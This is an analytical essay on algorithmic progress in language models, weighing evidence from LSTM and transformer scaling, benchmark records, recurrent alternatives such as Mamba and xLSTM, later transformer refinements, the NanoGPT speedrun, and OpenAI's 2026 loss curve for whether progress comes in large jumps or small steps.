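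Halving the remaining loss therefore took 64 times as much compute with an LSTM and 34 times as much with a transformer. With these exponents, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows as C^0.15, where C is the LSTM's compute, or about 1.4-fold for each tenfold increase in C. Droppo and Elibol found the LSTM better at small sizes and expected the transformer to overtake it as both grew.

So the claim that architecture never changes the slope looks wrong, at least for these two designs. The speech results show a gap that widens slowly, but they don't show that recurrent networks stop improving. Kaplan's language results look worse for the LSTM, but those LSTMs had no attention of any kind, and by 2020 nobody would have built a serious recurrent translator without it.

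### Did the transformer make the records jump?

If the transformer was a large lump of progress, its arrival might be visible in benchmark records. WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words that Salesforce researchers released in September 2016, is a suitable benchmark to check. It consists of whole Wikipedia articles, so long context is useful.

| Date | Record holder | Perplexity | Loss |
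|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Convolutional network (Facebook) | 37.2 | 3.62 |
| March 2018 | LSTM with added memories (DeepMind) | 29.2 | 3.37 |
| September 2018 | Transformer by Baevski and Auli (Facebook) | 20.5 | 3.02 |
| January 2019 | Transformer-XL (Google and Carnegie Mellon) | 18.3 | 2.91 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 17.5 | 2.86 |
| September 2019 | 8.3-billion-parameter transformer (Nvidia) | 10.8 | 2.38 |

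The record didn't move in June 2017. It took fifteen months for anyone to set one here with a transformer, but when Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli did, the improvement was large. Loss had fallen by 0.24 in the fifteen months to March 2018, and it fell by another 0.35 in the next six. At the earlier pace that would have taken 22 months. (A later version of their paper lowered the perplexity further, to 18.7.)

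The largest Transformer-XL model was bigger than its predecessors, but size explains only part of the improvement. A smaller version, with 151 million parameters, scored 24.0, while a recurrent network with the same number of parameters had scored 33.0 in March 2018.

The faster pace continued after September 2018. Loss fell by 0.64 over the following year, mostly because OpenAI and Nvidia trained much larger models on much more text. On a graph, these records look about as much like a line that bends in 2018 as a line with a step in it, and there are too few points before the bend to be confident in either description.

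On the Billion Word benchmark, whose sentences are shuffled, a large LSTM produced a bigger jump than the transformer did. In February 2016 Google researchers used that LSTM to cut the best single-model perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0, a fall in loss of 0.54. Shazeer's LSTM with specialised sub-networks reached 28.0 in January 2017. Twenty months later, Baevski and Auli's transformer reached 23.7, a further fall in loss of 0.17. The contrast with WikiText-103 fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage lies in its use of distant text.

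People were still arguing about this in 2025. In an online discussion that year, Thane Ruthenis, who expects the decisive advance in AI to come from outside today's language models, cited the move from simple fully connected networks to transformers as a clear case of discontinuous progress. One supporter added that language models had no smooth scaling laws before the transformer. Someone else replied that Hestness and colleagues had found such laws in LSTMs.

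Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, objected that Ruthenis had compressed several steps into one, since residual connections, LSTMs and attention had all come in between. Kwa said that at most the last step, from LSTM to transformer, counted as a single one, and that a graph of perplexity over time showed basically no break there. The graph showed a possible change in slope of less than a factor of two, which might itself come from a switch between two ways of measuring. He thought that transformers were better at using the rapidly growing supply of compute, and that this encouraged people to invest more.

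*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which tracks this kind of benchmark and is probably the source of the graph, also found that growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms did. The benchmark data are noisy. Kwa's description fits the Billion Word records well, but "basically no break" is too strong for WikiText-103, where the pace of improvement more than tripled. His explanation of the later progress still seems right.

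Ruthenis replied that performance was the wrong thing to look at. Nobody invented the car by tinkering with horses, yet average travel speeds may have risen quite smoothly as cars replaced them. A new kind of design often starts out worse than the old one, and people adopt it at about the point when it becomes slightly better, so performance records barely show the change. This is a good general point, but the transformer doesn't fit it well, because its inventors were working on the leading approach to translation and got there by removing recurrence from a system that already had attention.

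### Branwen and Christiano on a world without transformers

The records can't show what would have happened if nobody had invented the transformer. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen and Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, argued about this in 2021. Another participant had said that the effect of the step from LSTM to transformer was too small to count as a case of an algorithm suddenly beginning to scale.

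Branwen disagreed, saying that hardly anyone had built an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters because, as Kaplan's graph showed, LSTMs floundered past that size. Without the transformer, Branwen argued, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3, gotten poor results and given up. Other companies would never have built their imitations. Researchers would have concluded that recurrent networks had worked pretty well and that anything better needed new ideas or decades of faster chips. "We know what would've happened without Transformers: nothing," Branwen said, pointing out as evidence that no recurrent network had since appeared to continue the trend.

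Branwen's other evidence was the speech study. Extending its two exponents over the 36,400-fold increase in compute from those experiments to GPT-3 gives the transformer an advantage of only about 6.4 times, which Branwen admitted was not very impressive. Branwen reasonably treated this as a lower bound, because the speech models were already close to the lowest loss they could reach and language models were not. Branwen's claim that the transformer was already twice as efficient in the range tested is harder to reconcile with Droppo and Elibol's finding that the LSTM was better at small sizes. The factor of two may come from comparing the 64-fold and 34-fold increases in compute needed to halve the loss.

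Christiano accepted that transformers were a big deal but called Branwen's account "a bad guess at the counterfactual" and offered to bet on related questions. He said the counterfactual depends on what other researchers would have tried, which nobody can observe. He also asked which idea was supposed to be missing, since LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017. He wanted to know whether attention had never caught on in Branwen's scenario, or whether everyone had used it for translation but nobody had thought of self-attention. He might agree with Branwen about the consequences of some versions of this scenario, but he found those versions implausible and so not very interesting.

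He also described the kind of case that would worry him: researchers have 10³⁰ FLOP to spend but are using methods that stop improving at 10²⁵, and someone finds a method that is more than ten times as efficient. That would produce a very fast takeoff. The performance of Kaplan's LSTMs had levelled off at sizes far below what a large laboratory could afford, but few people were then spending large amounts of compute on them. Branwen thought the transformer did fit the pattern, because it was a distinct family of algorithms rather than a tweak or two away from the old one, and the longer its discovery had taken, the more unused compute would have been available for it.

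Branwen was wrong about how big recurrent networks had been. RNMT+ had about 375 million parameters, Google's 2016 language model had about a billion, and the largest of Shazeer's LSTMs with sub-networks had 137 billion. Google was willing to build very large recurrent networks before it had the transformer. OpenAI had also trained a recurrent network for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews, two months before the transformer paper.

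Experiments from the years just before the exchange also give reason to ask Christiano's question about the missing idea. In November 2019 the independent researcher Stephen Merity added a single attention head to an LSTM and nearly matched a transformer of similar size at predicting Wikipedia text letter by letter, after less than a day of training on one GPU. He published the work partly to suggest that the field could have developed differently. In February 2021 Tao Lei combined a fast recurrent network with a little attention and matched or beat leading transformers on three language-modelling benchmarks, including WikiText-103 and Billion Word, using a third to a tenth of the training compute.

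These models were small by the standards of GPT-3, and both researchers had seen transformers. But the models show that Kaplan's LSTMs were weaker than the networks people could build from LSTMs and attention. Branwen's forecast is plausible for a world without attention, but much less plausible for a world that has everything in the 2016 literature except the idea of dropping recurrence.

### Would someone else have found it?

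An argument from 2026 makes a permanent plateau look even less likely. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the transformer's growing gain over the LSTM, which Gundlach and colleagues measured. It argues that such an advantage becomes easier to notice as people use more compute. At small scale, a new design can lose to a carefully tuned old one just because nobody has tuned it yet, but at large scale its advantage is big enough to win anyway.

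Forethought reasons that if the world had reached 2026 without the transformer, even a very bad implementation might be 100 times better than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, and nobody could miss an improvement that large. More compute therefore partly replaces research taste, the ability to tell which ideas deserve more work.

This contradicts the advice of Hestness and colleagues to choose architectures using small datasets. The speech results show the danger of following that advice, because a laboratory that compared the two designs only at the smallest sizes would have kept the LSTM.

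Applying the argument to Branwen's world is circular, though, because Forethought assumes that training runs keep growing, whereas Branwen thinks poor returns from recurrent networks would have stopped that growth. If nobody ran large experiments, nobody would see the transformer's advantage at large scale.

Two things weaken this reply. Chips were getting cheaper regardless of language modelling, since people also wanted them for games, images and speech. And the advantage was measurable without a huge budget. Forethought cites a 28-fold gain at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one good GPU could perform in a few hours in 2018. Once somebody had the idea of a language model built from self-attention, a student could have found out that it worked. It is unclear how long the idea itself would have taken, and a growing compute budget helps less with that.

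### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Branwen's remark that no better recurrent network had appeared was true in 2021 and stayed true until December 2023, when Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba.

An LSTM can't process a passage in parallel because its gates at each step depend on its memory from the previous step, through functions that can't be rearranged. Mamba removes that dependence. Each number h in its memory follows a rule of the form

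hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where aₜ and bₜ depend only on the layer's input at position t. Two steps in a row then collapse into one step of the same form:

h₂ = a₂(a₁h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

So a chip can merge steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. A passage of 1,024 tokens takes about ten rounds of merging instead of 1,024 steps one after another. Because aₜ depends on the input, the input can still determine what the network keeps and what it discards. Mamba also gives each channel 16 numbers of memory instead of one, and holds them in the fastest part of the chip's memory during the computation.

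Gu and Dao compared Mamba with a transformer that had the best refinements of the time, at sizes from about 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the loss curves nearly coincided. A version of Mamba with about 3 billion parameters did as well on standard tests as transformers twice its size. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as a transformer, because it had no growing store of keys and values to read.

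Much of this was within reach in 2017. Salesforce's quasi-recurrent network of November 2016, the one that scored 33.0 on WikiText-103, already had gates that depended only on the input. In September 2017 Eric Martin and Chris Cundy used the pairwise merging to train such networks faster. Without transformers, somebody might have combined these pieces and given the network a bigger memory sooner. It actually took more than six years, but for most of that time there was little need for it.

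Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM in the 1990s, took another route. *xLSTM* (2024), which he wrote with colleagues in Linz, starts from the old design's weaknesses. Each LSTM cell stores a single number, so the network has little room and does badly on rare words, and training can't run in parallel. The new version gives most layers a table as memory, with the update

Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ

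where k and v are a key and a value, f is a gate for forgetting and i a gate for writing. Apart from the gates, this is the update in Schmidhuber's fast weights. A query reads from the table, as in the linear transformers that Schlag and colleagues studied.

Hochreiter's group added the changes to an ordinary LSTM one after another, in networks of roughly 400 to 600 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens.

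| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain stack of LSTM layers | over 2,000 |
| With residual connections and normalization | 35.5 |
| With wider blocks, as in a transformer's feed-forward step | 26.0 |
| With exponential gates, which can overrule earlier storage decisions | 17.7 |
| With table memories | 13.5 |
| Transformer of similar size, for comparison | 14.3 |

The first big improvement used techniques from 2015 and 2016, and table memories are older than the LSTM. Each step might appear to contribute a very different amount if the steps were added in another order, as happened in Domhan's translation experiments. But no single step brings an LSTM to the transformer's level, so a rival in 2018 would have needed several good ideas, whereas the transformer took one bold idea and a lot of tuning.

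*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) extends the comparison to models of up to 7 billion parameters. At equal compute, the xLSTM models reached a lower loss than transformers, and their advantage grew with longer passages, where attention requires the most computation. This is close to the reverse of Kaplan's result.

The comparison has limits. Hochreiter's group is affiliated with a company that develops xLSTM. The transformers were also dense, meaning that they used every parameter on every token, but most of the largest models were no longer dense by then. Average loss also doesn't reveal a weakness that shows up in other tests.

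### What these networks still borrow from attention

A memory of fixed size can't hold a text of unlimited length word for word. In June 2024 Nvidia researchers trained transformers and Mamba models with 8 billion parameters on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks, but fell behind on tasks that require learning from examples in the input or exact copying, such as finding one person's number in a long telephone book. This weakness has little effect on loss, since most words in most texts don't depend on an exact detail from thousands of words back.

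Adding a few attention layers fixes this weakness. Nvidia's hybrid had 24 Mamba layers, 28 feed-forward layers and only four attention layers, and it beat the pure transformer on all twelve standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. Several developers have since released hybrid models whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | Developer | Date | Recurrent part | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
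| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax | January 2025 | Linear attention | 1 layer in 8 |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | September 2025 | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 |
| Granite 4.0 | IBM | October 2025 | Mamba-2 | 1 in 10 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot | October 2025 | Variant of Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | February 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 |

The last column leaves out feed-forward layers. Gated DeltaNet descends from the improved fast-weight rule of Schlag and colleagues. The main attraction of using attention in only some layers is that it saves memory. A model with attention in one layer out of four stores about a quarter as many keys and values as one with attention in every layer, which matters a great deal when the input is hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

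MiniMax had tried hybrids but went back to full attention in every layer for its M2 model in October 2025. Its engineers reported that the hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the usual tests, but at larger scale had done worse at reasoning that combines several facts. The flagship models of DeepSeek and Moonshot also used attention in every layer throughout 2025. Nobody has publicly shown a purely recurrent network that equals the best transformers at the largest scale.

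In one of the worlds Christiano asked about, people combine attention with recurrence and never take the recurrence out. The hybrids resemble the models people would have built in that world, which suggests that language models could have scaled a long way there. The modern evidence on networks without any attention is more mixed. Purely recurrent networks match transformers on loss at moderate sizes but can't reliably look things up. Branwen's pessimism still seems about right for the plain LSTM of 2017.

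Mamba and xLSTM benefited from earlier work on transformers, so they don't show that the transformer merely reached this performance first. Their designers knew what loss a neural network could reach with a given amount of compute, because transformers had already reached it. They had a strong baseline to measure against at every step, along with data, training recipes and chips that companies had developed for transformers. They also borrowed queries, keys and values, wide feed-forward blocks and deep residual stacks. A researcher in 2018 would have had far less guidance and much less money.

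But hindsight also makes the alternatives look slower to develop than they might have been. After 2018 most people who could have improved recurrent networks were improving transformers instead, and a recurrent design had to beat well-tuned transformers before anyone would switch to it. Without transformers, the same people would have worked on recurrent or convolutional networks. The six and a half years between the transformer and Mamba are therefore a poor estimate of how much longer progress would have taken without the transformer, and could be too long or too short.

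## Small improvements to the transformer from 2018 to 2026

Most people who worked on language models after 2018 made small changes to the transformer. In its report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) still describes its pretraining as "empirically-driven iterative improvements to our architecture and data". If AI progress comes in small steps, eight years of such changes should add up to an advance comparable to the transformer itself.

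### The 2017 block and a 2026 block

A language model is mostly a stack of blocks, each made of an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with downloadable weights in January 2026, still has this structure, but it uses a newer version of almost every part.

| Part | Base transformer, 2017 | Kimi K2.5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 65 million | about 1 trillion, 32 billion of them used per token |
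| Layers | 6 in each half | 61, decoder only |
| Numbers in each token's vector | 512 | 7,168 |
| Normalization | After each step | Before each step, in a simpler form |
| Position | Sine waves added to the input | Rotation of queries and keys in every layer |
| Attention | 8 heads, each storing its own keys and values | 64 heads sharing one compressed record |
| Feed-forward step | One network | 384 small gated networks, 8 chosen per token, and one always on |
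| Optimizer | Adam | A version of Muon |

Normalization moved from after each step, LayerNorm(x + step(x)), to before it, x + step(norm(x)), as in GPT-2. Training signals can then pass through the residual connections uninterrupted. In 2020 Ruibin Xiong and colleagues showed that the original order produces very large updates near the top of the network when training begins, which explains why it needed a learning rate that started low. Newer models also use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the typical size of its entries without first subtracting their average.

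The feed-forward step gained a gate, rather like those in an LSTM:

FFN(x) = (swish(xW₁) ⊙ xV)·W₂

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and swish is a smooth version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first vector controls how much of the second gets through. The third matrix, V, adds parameters, so designers usually make the step a third narrower to compensate. Noam Shazeer found in 2020 that gates lowered the loss in models of equal size, but he offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence".

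Rotary positions, which Jianlin Su and colleagues published in 2021, replaced the sine waves. They treat each pair of numbers in a query or key as a point on a plane, and rotate it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query q is at position m and the key k is at position n, the dot product of the rotated pairs is

q′·k′ = |q||k|·cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

where φ is the angle between them before rotation and θ is the rotation per token. Only the distance m − n matters. Two identical pairs of length 1, with θ = 0.1, give about 0.88 when they are five tokens apart, whether they stand at positions 5 and 10 or at 1,005 and 1,010. A later technique called YaRN adjusts the rotations so that a model trained mostly on short texts can handle long ones after a little extra training.

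The changes to attention save memory by storing fewer numbers for keys and values, which in GPT-3 took about 2.4 million numbers per token. In 2019 Shazeer proposed letting all the heads share a single set of keys and values, which saved much of that memory but made the model slightly worse. In 2023 Google researchers recovered some of the lost quality by giving each small group of heads its own shared set. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced a method that stores one short vector per layer, from which each head computes its own keys and values. Kimi K2.5 uses DeepSeek's method and stores about 35,000 numbers per token, although it has nearly six times as many parameters as GPT-3.

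A mixture of experts splits the feed-forward step into many small networks and sends each token to a few of them. Shazeer's LSTM with sub-networks used the same idea slightly before the transformer. Kimi K2.5 takes about as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, but it has about thirty times as many parameters for storing knowledge.

The newest improvement is to the optimizer. Adam sets the size of the update separately for each parameter. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others developed in 2024, works on a whole matrix at a time. An update to a matrix usually pushes strongly in a few directions and weakly in all the others, and Muon makes the strengths more even. Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half the compute of Adam. But when Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned all the optimizers with equal care, the speedup over Adam from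 methods like Muon was only 1.4 times for models with 100 million parameters, and 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. So the gain may shrink with scale, whereas the transformer's gain over the LSTM grew.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models, estimates the combined effect of these changes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He credits the mixture of experts with a twofold or perhaps threefold gain in compute efficiency. He takes from Gundlach and colleagues a gain of less than 1.5 times for five other changes together, including gates, rotary positions and the new normalization, and allows another factor of two for tricks they didn't test. Excluding a 2022 correction to how laboratories divided compute between bigger models and more data, he guesses that changes to the core learning method have improved efficiency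 less than tenfold since 2018, or around 30% a year.

The total leaves out the memory savings in attention because Byrnes couldn't find a way to quantify them. This is a large omission, since a model that runs out of memory at 10,000 tokens can't work through a large codebase, however low its loss.

### Modifications that did not carry over

Researchers have proposed many more changes to the transformer than the ones used in Kimi K2.5. In February 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google, including Shazeer, rebuilt dozens of published modifications in one piece of software. They trained a baseline model of 223 million parameters on web text, trained each variant the same way, and tested the models on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained the variants separately on translation.

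Most of the modifications tested made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly minor changes, used more parameters or computation, or had been developed in the software used to test them. Gates lowered the loss from 1.84 to 1.79, RMSNorm lowered it from 1.84 to 1.82, and mixtures of experts also helped.

Narang and colleagues suspected that many published gains depended on details of the original code. They mostly kept the baseline's training settings because they reasonably thought a good modification shouldn't need everything around it retuned. This is a strict test, and some of the modifications that failed might have done better with more tuning. The transformer itself needed new training settings before it worked, and it would have looked poor in a comparison that used settings chosen for LSTMs.

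The result suggests that the number of papers overstates how much progress came from small advances. A count of transformer variants in 2021 would have shown dozens of small advances, but only a handful were useful outside the laboratory that published them. The changes that passed the test have lasted, and gates, RMSNorm and mixtures of experts are all in Kimi K2.5.

### Better models or better data

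Many of the improvements since 2018 were made outside the model itself, including in the training data. GPT-2's training text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 anyone could download far larger collections, which researchers had filtered with a classifier trained to recognise the text that helps a model most.

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, published an experiment that separated progress in model recipes from progress in training data. They chose one public recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe included the architecture, optimizer and training settings. The first was GPT-2's, from 2019, and the last was that of OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using between 10¹⁷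 and 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Losses on different datasets can't be compared directly, so Patel and Han used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvements in models over the six years had the same effect as multiplying compute by 3.7, and the improvements in data had the same effect as multiplying it by 12. On a log scale, models account for about a third of the progress and data for about two thirds.

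The gains from recipes and datasets seemed nearly independent. When Patel and Han tried all 49 pairings at one compute budget, a fixed bonus for each recipe plus one for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. But multiplying the separate gains of 3.7 and 12 gives 44, while moving directly from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair gave 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Either the gains overlap more than the 88% figure would imply or the estimates are noisy, and probably both. One recipe, from 2022, beat GPT-2's at all the smaller budgets but did worse at the largest.

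Patel and Han give several reasons to be cautious about the 3.7 figure. Their largest run used about an eighth of GPT-1's training compute, so changes whose benefit grows with scale would hardly show up. They chose settings carefully but couldn't search all of them. More efficient attention gains nothing in this test, because its benefit comes when people use the model on long texts. Careful filtering may matter most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes over a small, clean collection.

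The most important caveat is that compute-equivalent gain measured in small training runs can miss the value of changes that make larger runs possible. As laboratories used more chips and longer texts, training runs became unstable, ran out of memory or left chips idle. Much of the work on architecture since 2019 removed these obstacles. For example, a large run might fail without a new placement for normalization that saves no compute in a small run. Measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP, that change would show no compute-equivalent gain.

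This weakens the case that small changes to the model mattered little, but it doesn't show how much they mattered. The experiment also doesn't measure the transformer's own contribution, since the 2019 recipe already used a transformer.

### Two long records of falling costs

The cost of matching GPT-2 is easy to track because people keep doing it for fun. OpenAI trained the model in 2019 for about $43,000, according to an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founders. By early 2026, Karpathy's own program, nanochat, could train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, in three hours on eight GPUs. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years. The table shows a rough breakdown suggested by Byrnes, with a last column added to give each item's share on a logarithmic scale.

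| Source of the saving | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5 | 25% |
| Tuning for the particular chips and software | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

He based the hardware figure on published price trends, but the other figures are guesses, chosen to fit his wider account and to multiply to 600. Like Patel and Han, he gives data a larger share than models. No single item dominates, and "better data" may cover a hundred separate decisions about what to keep.

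A public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, offers much more detail. Contestants start from a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and use eight GPUs to try to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The average record cut the time by only about 4%.

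METR, with help from an AI coding assistant, judged how deep the idea behind each of the 77 records was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new software library, multiplied the speed by about 21. Deeper ideas, including Muon, which first appeared among these records, multiplied it by only about 1.5. Techniques that contestants took directly from elsewhere multiplied the speed by 6.7, techniques they adapted by 3.0, and ideas they invented by 1.6. Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. One of these systems found a bug that had caused one of the program's settings to have no effect for months.

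The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work. Most of that time went into failed ideas, which don't appear in the list of records.

The contest's progress looks granular until March 2026, but two much larger improvements followed. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record since January 2025. For well over a year, no entry cut the time by more than about 8%, and most cut it by less than 4%. Then one entry cut it by 41%, from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds, and in October 2026 Herman Brunborg's own entry cut it by another 83%, to 6.7 seconds.

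The 41% entry combined arithmetic that took less compute, a new set of optimizers, fewer layers, a large table of short phrases and several other changes, though anyone who saw only the times would have taken it for a single breakthrough.

Brunborg's entry, by contrast, had one main idea. The computer's CPUs had been mostly idle while the GPUs trained the model, so he used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, recording which tokens tend to follow each sequence of words. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Some passages in the test text, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, occur only a few times in the table. On these, a model had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 with them. Most of the benefit, however, came from much more ordinary phrases.

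Measured in logarithms, that one step accounts for about 30% of all the progress since May 2024. It would probably help a large laboratory much less. Most common phrases already appear many times in a training set of trillions of tokens, and a large model can store far more of them than one with 124 million parameters. The contest also rewards only low loss on one kind of text. Still, nobody looking at the first 77 records would have predicted a sixfold speedup from one entry, so a long run of small steps is weak evidence that the next step will be small.

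The contest can't show whether a technique matters more in a bigger model, because the target and the number of GPUs never change. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach, lead author of the study of algorithmic progress that compared LSTMs with transformers, used the contest as a second way to measure the fall in costs. He estimates that the cost has fallen about 75-fold since the original GPT-2, while Parker Whitfill, counting time on fixed hardware, gets about 700-fold. They agree much more closely on how efficiently training uses arithmetic, which both estimate improved by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 each year. Patel and Han's joint figure is 1.57.

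### Amodei's compute multipliers

The large laboratories may be doing much better than these public records suggest. In a January 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", his term for improvements that give the same result for less money. He said most cut the cost by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and an occasional one by about 10. He guessed that together they cut it by a factor of about 4 each year.

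At that rate, a year's progress takes seven or eight of the small multipliers, or two of the medium ones. A single tenfold multiplier equals about 20 months of progress. Amodei's account therefore includes some large improvements as well as a great many small ones, and the large ones could supply a good part of the total, depending on how often "once in a while" is. He didn't say which ideas he meant, or whether any of them changed the architecture.

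Byrnes doesn't believe the total. Anthropic's founders have worked on transformers for about seven years, and he thinks Amodei's account implies that their methods became at least 3,000 times more efficient in that time, even allowing for a slower start. He suspects double counting. A company might buy more chips, find that they spend more time waiting for one another, and then restore the old efficiency with clever programming. Counting both the chips and the programming as progress would count one gain twice. Tuning for hardware also has a limit, since no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.

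The objection is a good one for that sort of tuning, but Amodei can see methods that outsiders can't. Some of the gap between 1.6 times a year and 4 times a year could also come from better data, and some may come from comparing small public models with large private ones.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gave outsiders a rare look at progress inside a leading laboratory (Pachocki, 2026). It reported the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, measured on code from the company's own software that the models had not trained on. Pachocki argued that companies should use this number as a shared basis for safety standards.

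overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. In terms of probability, GPT-4 typically gave the right token about a 40% chance, and the later model about 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, fits two straight lines to the 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown instead, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

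The early part of the curve is oddly flat. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and steady improvement starting with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025. So the first part of the 2026 improvement only recovered a level that OpenAI had already reached with a larger model.

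Measurement problems could explain some of the flatness. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not adjust for this. If a new tokenizer cuts a passage into 90 tokens instead of 100, the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens, so the average could rise from 0.91 to 1.01 even though the model predicts the passage as well as before. This could have hidden real progress in 2023 and 2024. The test text is also fairly small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve might be an artefact. These problems would not easily explain a long fall in 2026, unless the tokenizer or the test changed again.

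If the fall is real, we still need to know how much compute went into it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that, nobody can tell a better method from more compute, or convert the fall into a compute-equivalent gain. For example, using invented constants, if the irreducible loss on this text is 0.5, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes 95 times as much compute with a scaling exponent of 0.1, and about 9,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.05. Raschka also mentions the proportion of code in the training text as the kind of dull detail that still brings gains. On a test made of code, changing that proportion alone would move the curve.

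One explanation people discussed for the bend in the curve was that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, prefers a more ordinary explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that the bend matches the arrival, in about March 2026, of a model code-named Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied two years of human research at once, and then used the computing power it had built up in the meantime. gw isn't certain of this explanation, but thinks any alternative should have to improve on it and that METR should have included it.

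Public estimates of progress suggest that a two-year backlog would be roughly equivalent to having 2.6 times the compute, at 1.6 times a year, or 16 times the compute, at Amodei's rate. The lower figure looks too small to account for most of the fall, so if gw is right, either larger runs caused much of it or OpenAI's research was moving considerably faster than public research. None of this rules out some help from AI systems.

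The bend in the curve is poor evidence for one large insight, because the graph shows when OpenAI finished its models, not when anyone had the ideas in them. If a company holds back ten improvements of 1.2 times and three of 2 times, then trains a new model with all of them, that model will be about 50 times more efficient than the last one, even though no single idea more than doubled efficiency. The 41% record in the NanoGPT contest was a smaller example of such a bundle, which people know only because the contest publishes its code. To find a single large insight in OpenAI's curve, someone would have to train a model with and without the suspected idea, on the same text and with the same compute, and OpenAI has published no such comparison.

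A second company's curve might help a little. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki with Anthropic's figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows loss falling over time at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The levels aren't directly comparable, because companies use different tokenizers, but the timing of any bends could still be informative. A backlog at OpenAI should bend only OpenAI's curve, whereas an idea that both companies picked up quickly should bend both. Both curves could also bend at once for a more ordinary reason, such as a new generation of chips that both companies bought in the same year.

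The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist reports that OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced its first reasoning model, o1. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why this shouldn't be the same speedup arriving later at another company. If so, the jumps at both companies reflect one change in training methods. A single jump, such as OpenAI's, may also combine many changes.

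That change came after pretraining, so the loss curve doesn't show it. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as the best models improve overall, with a range of 35% to 75%.

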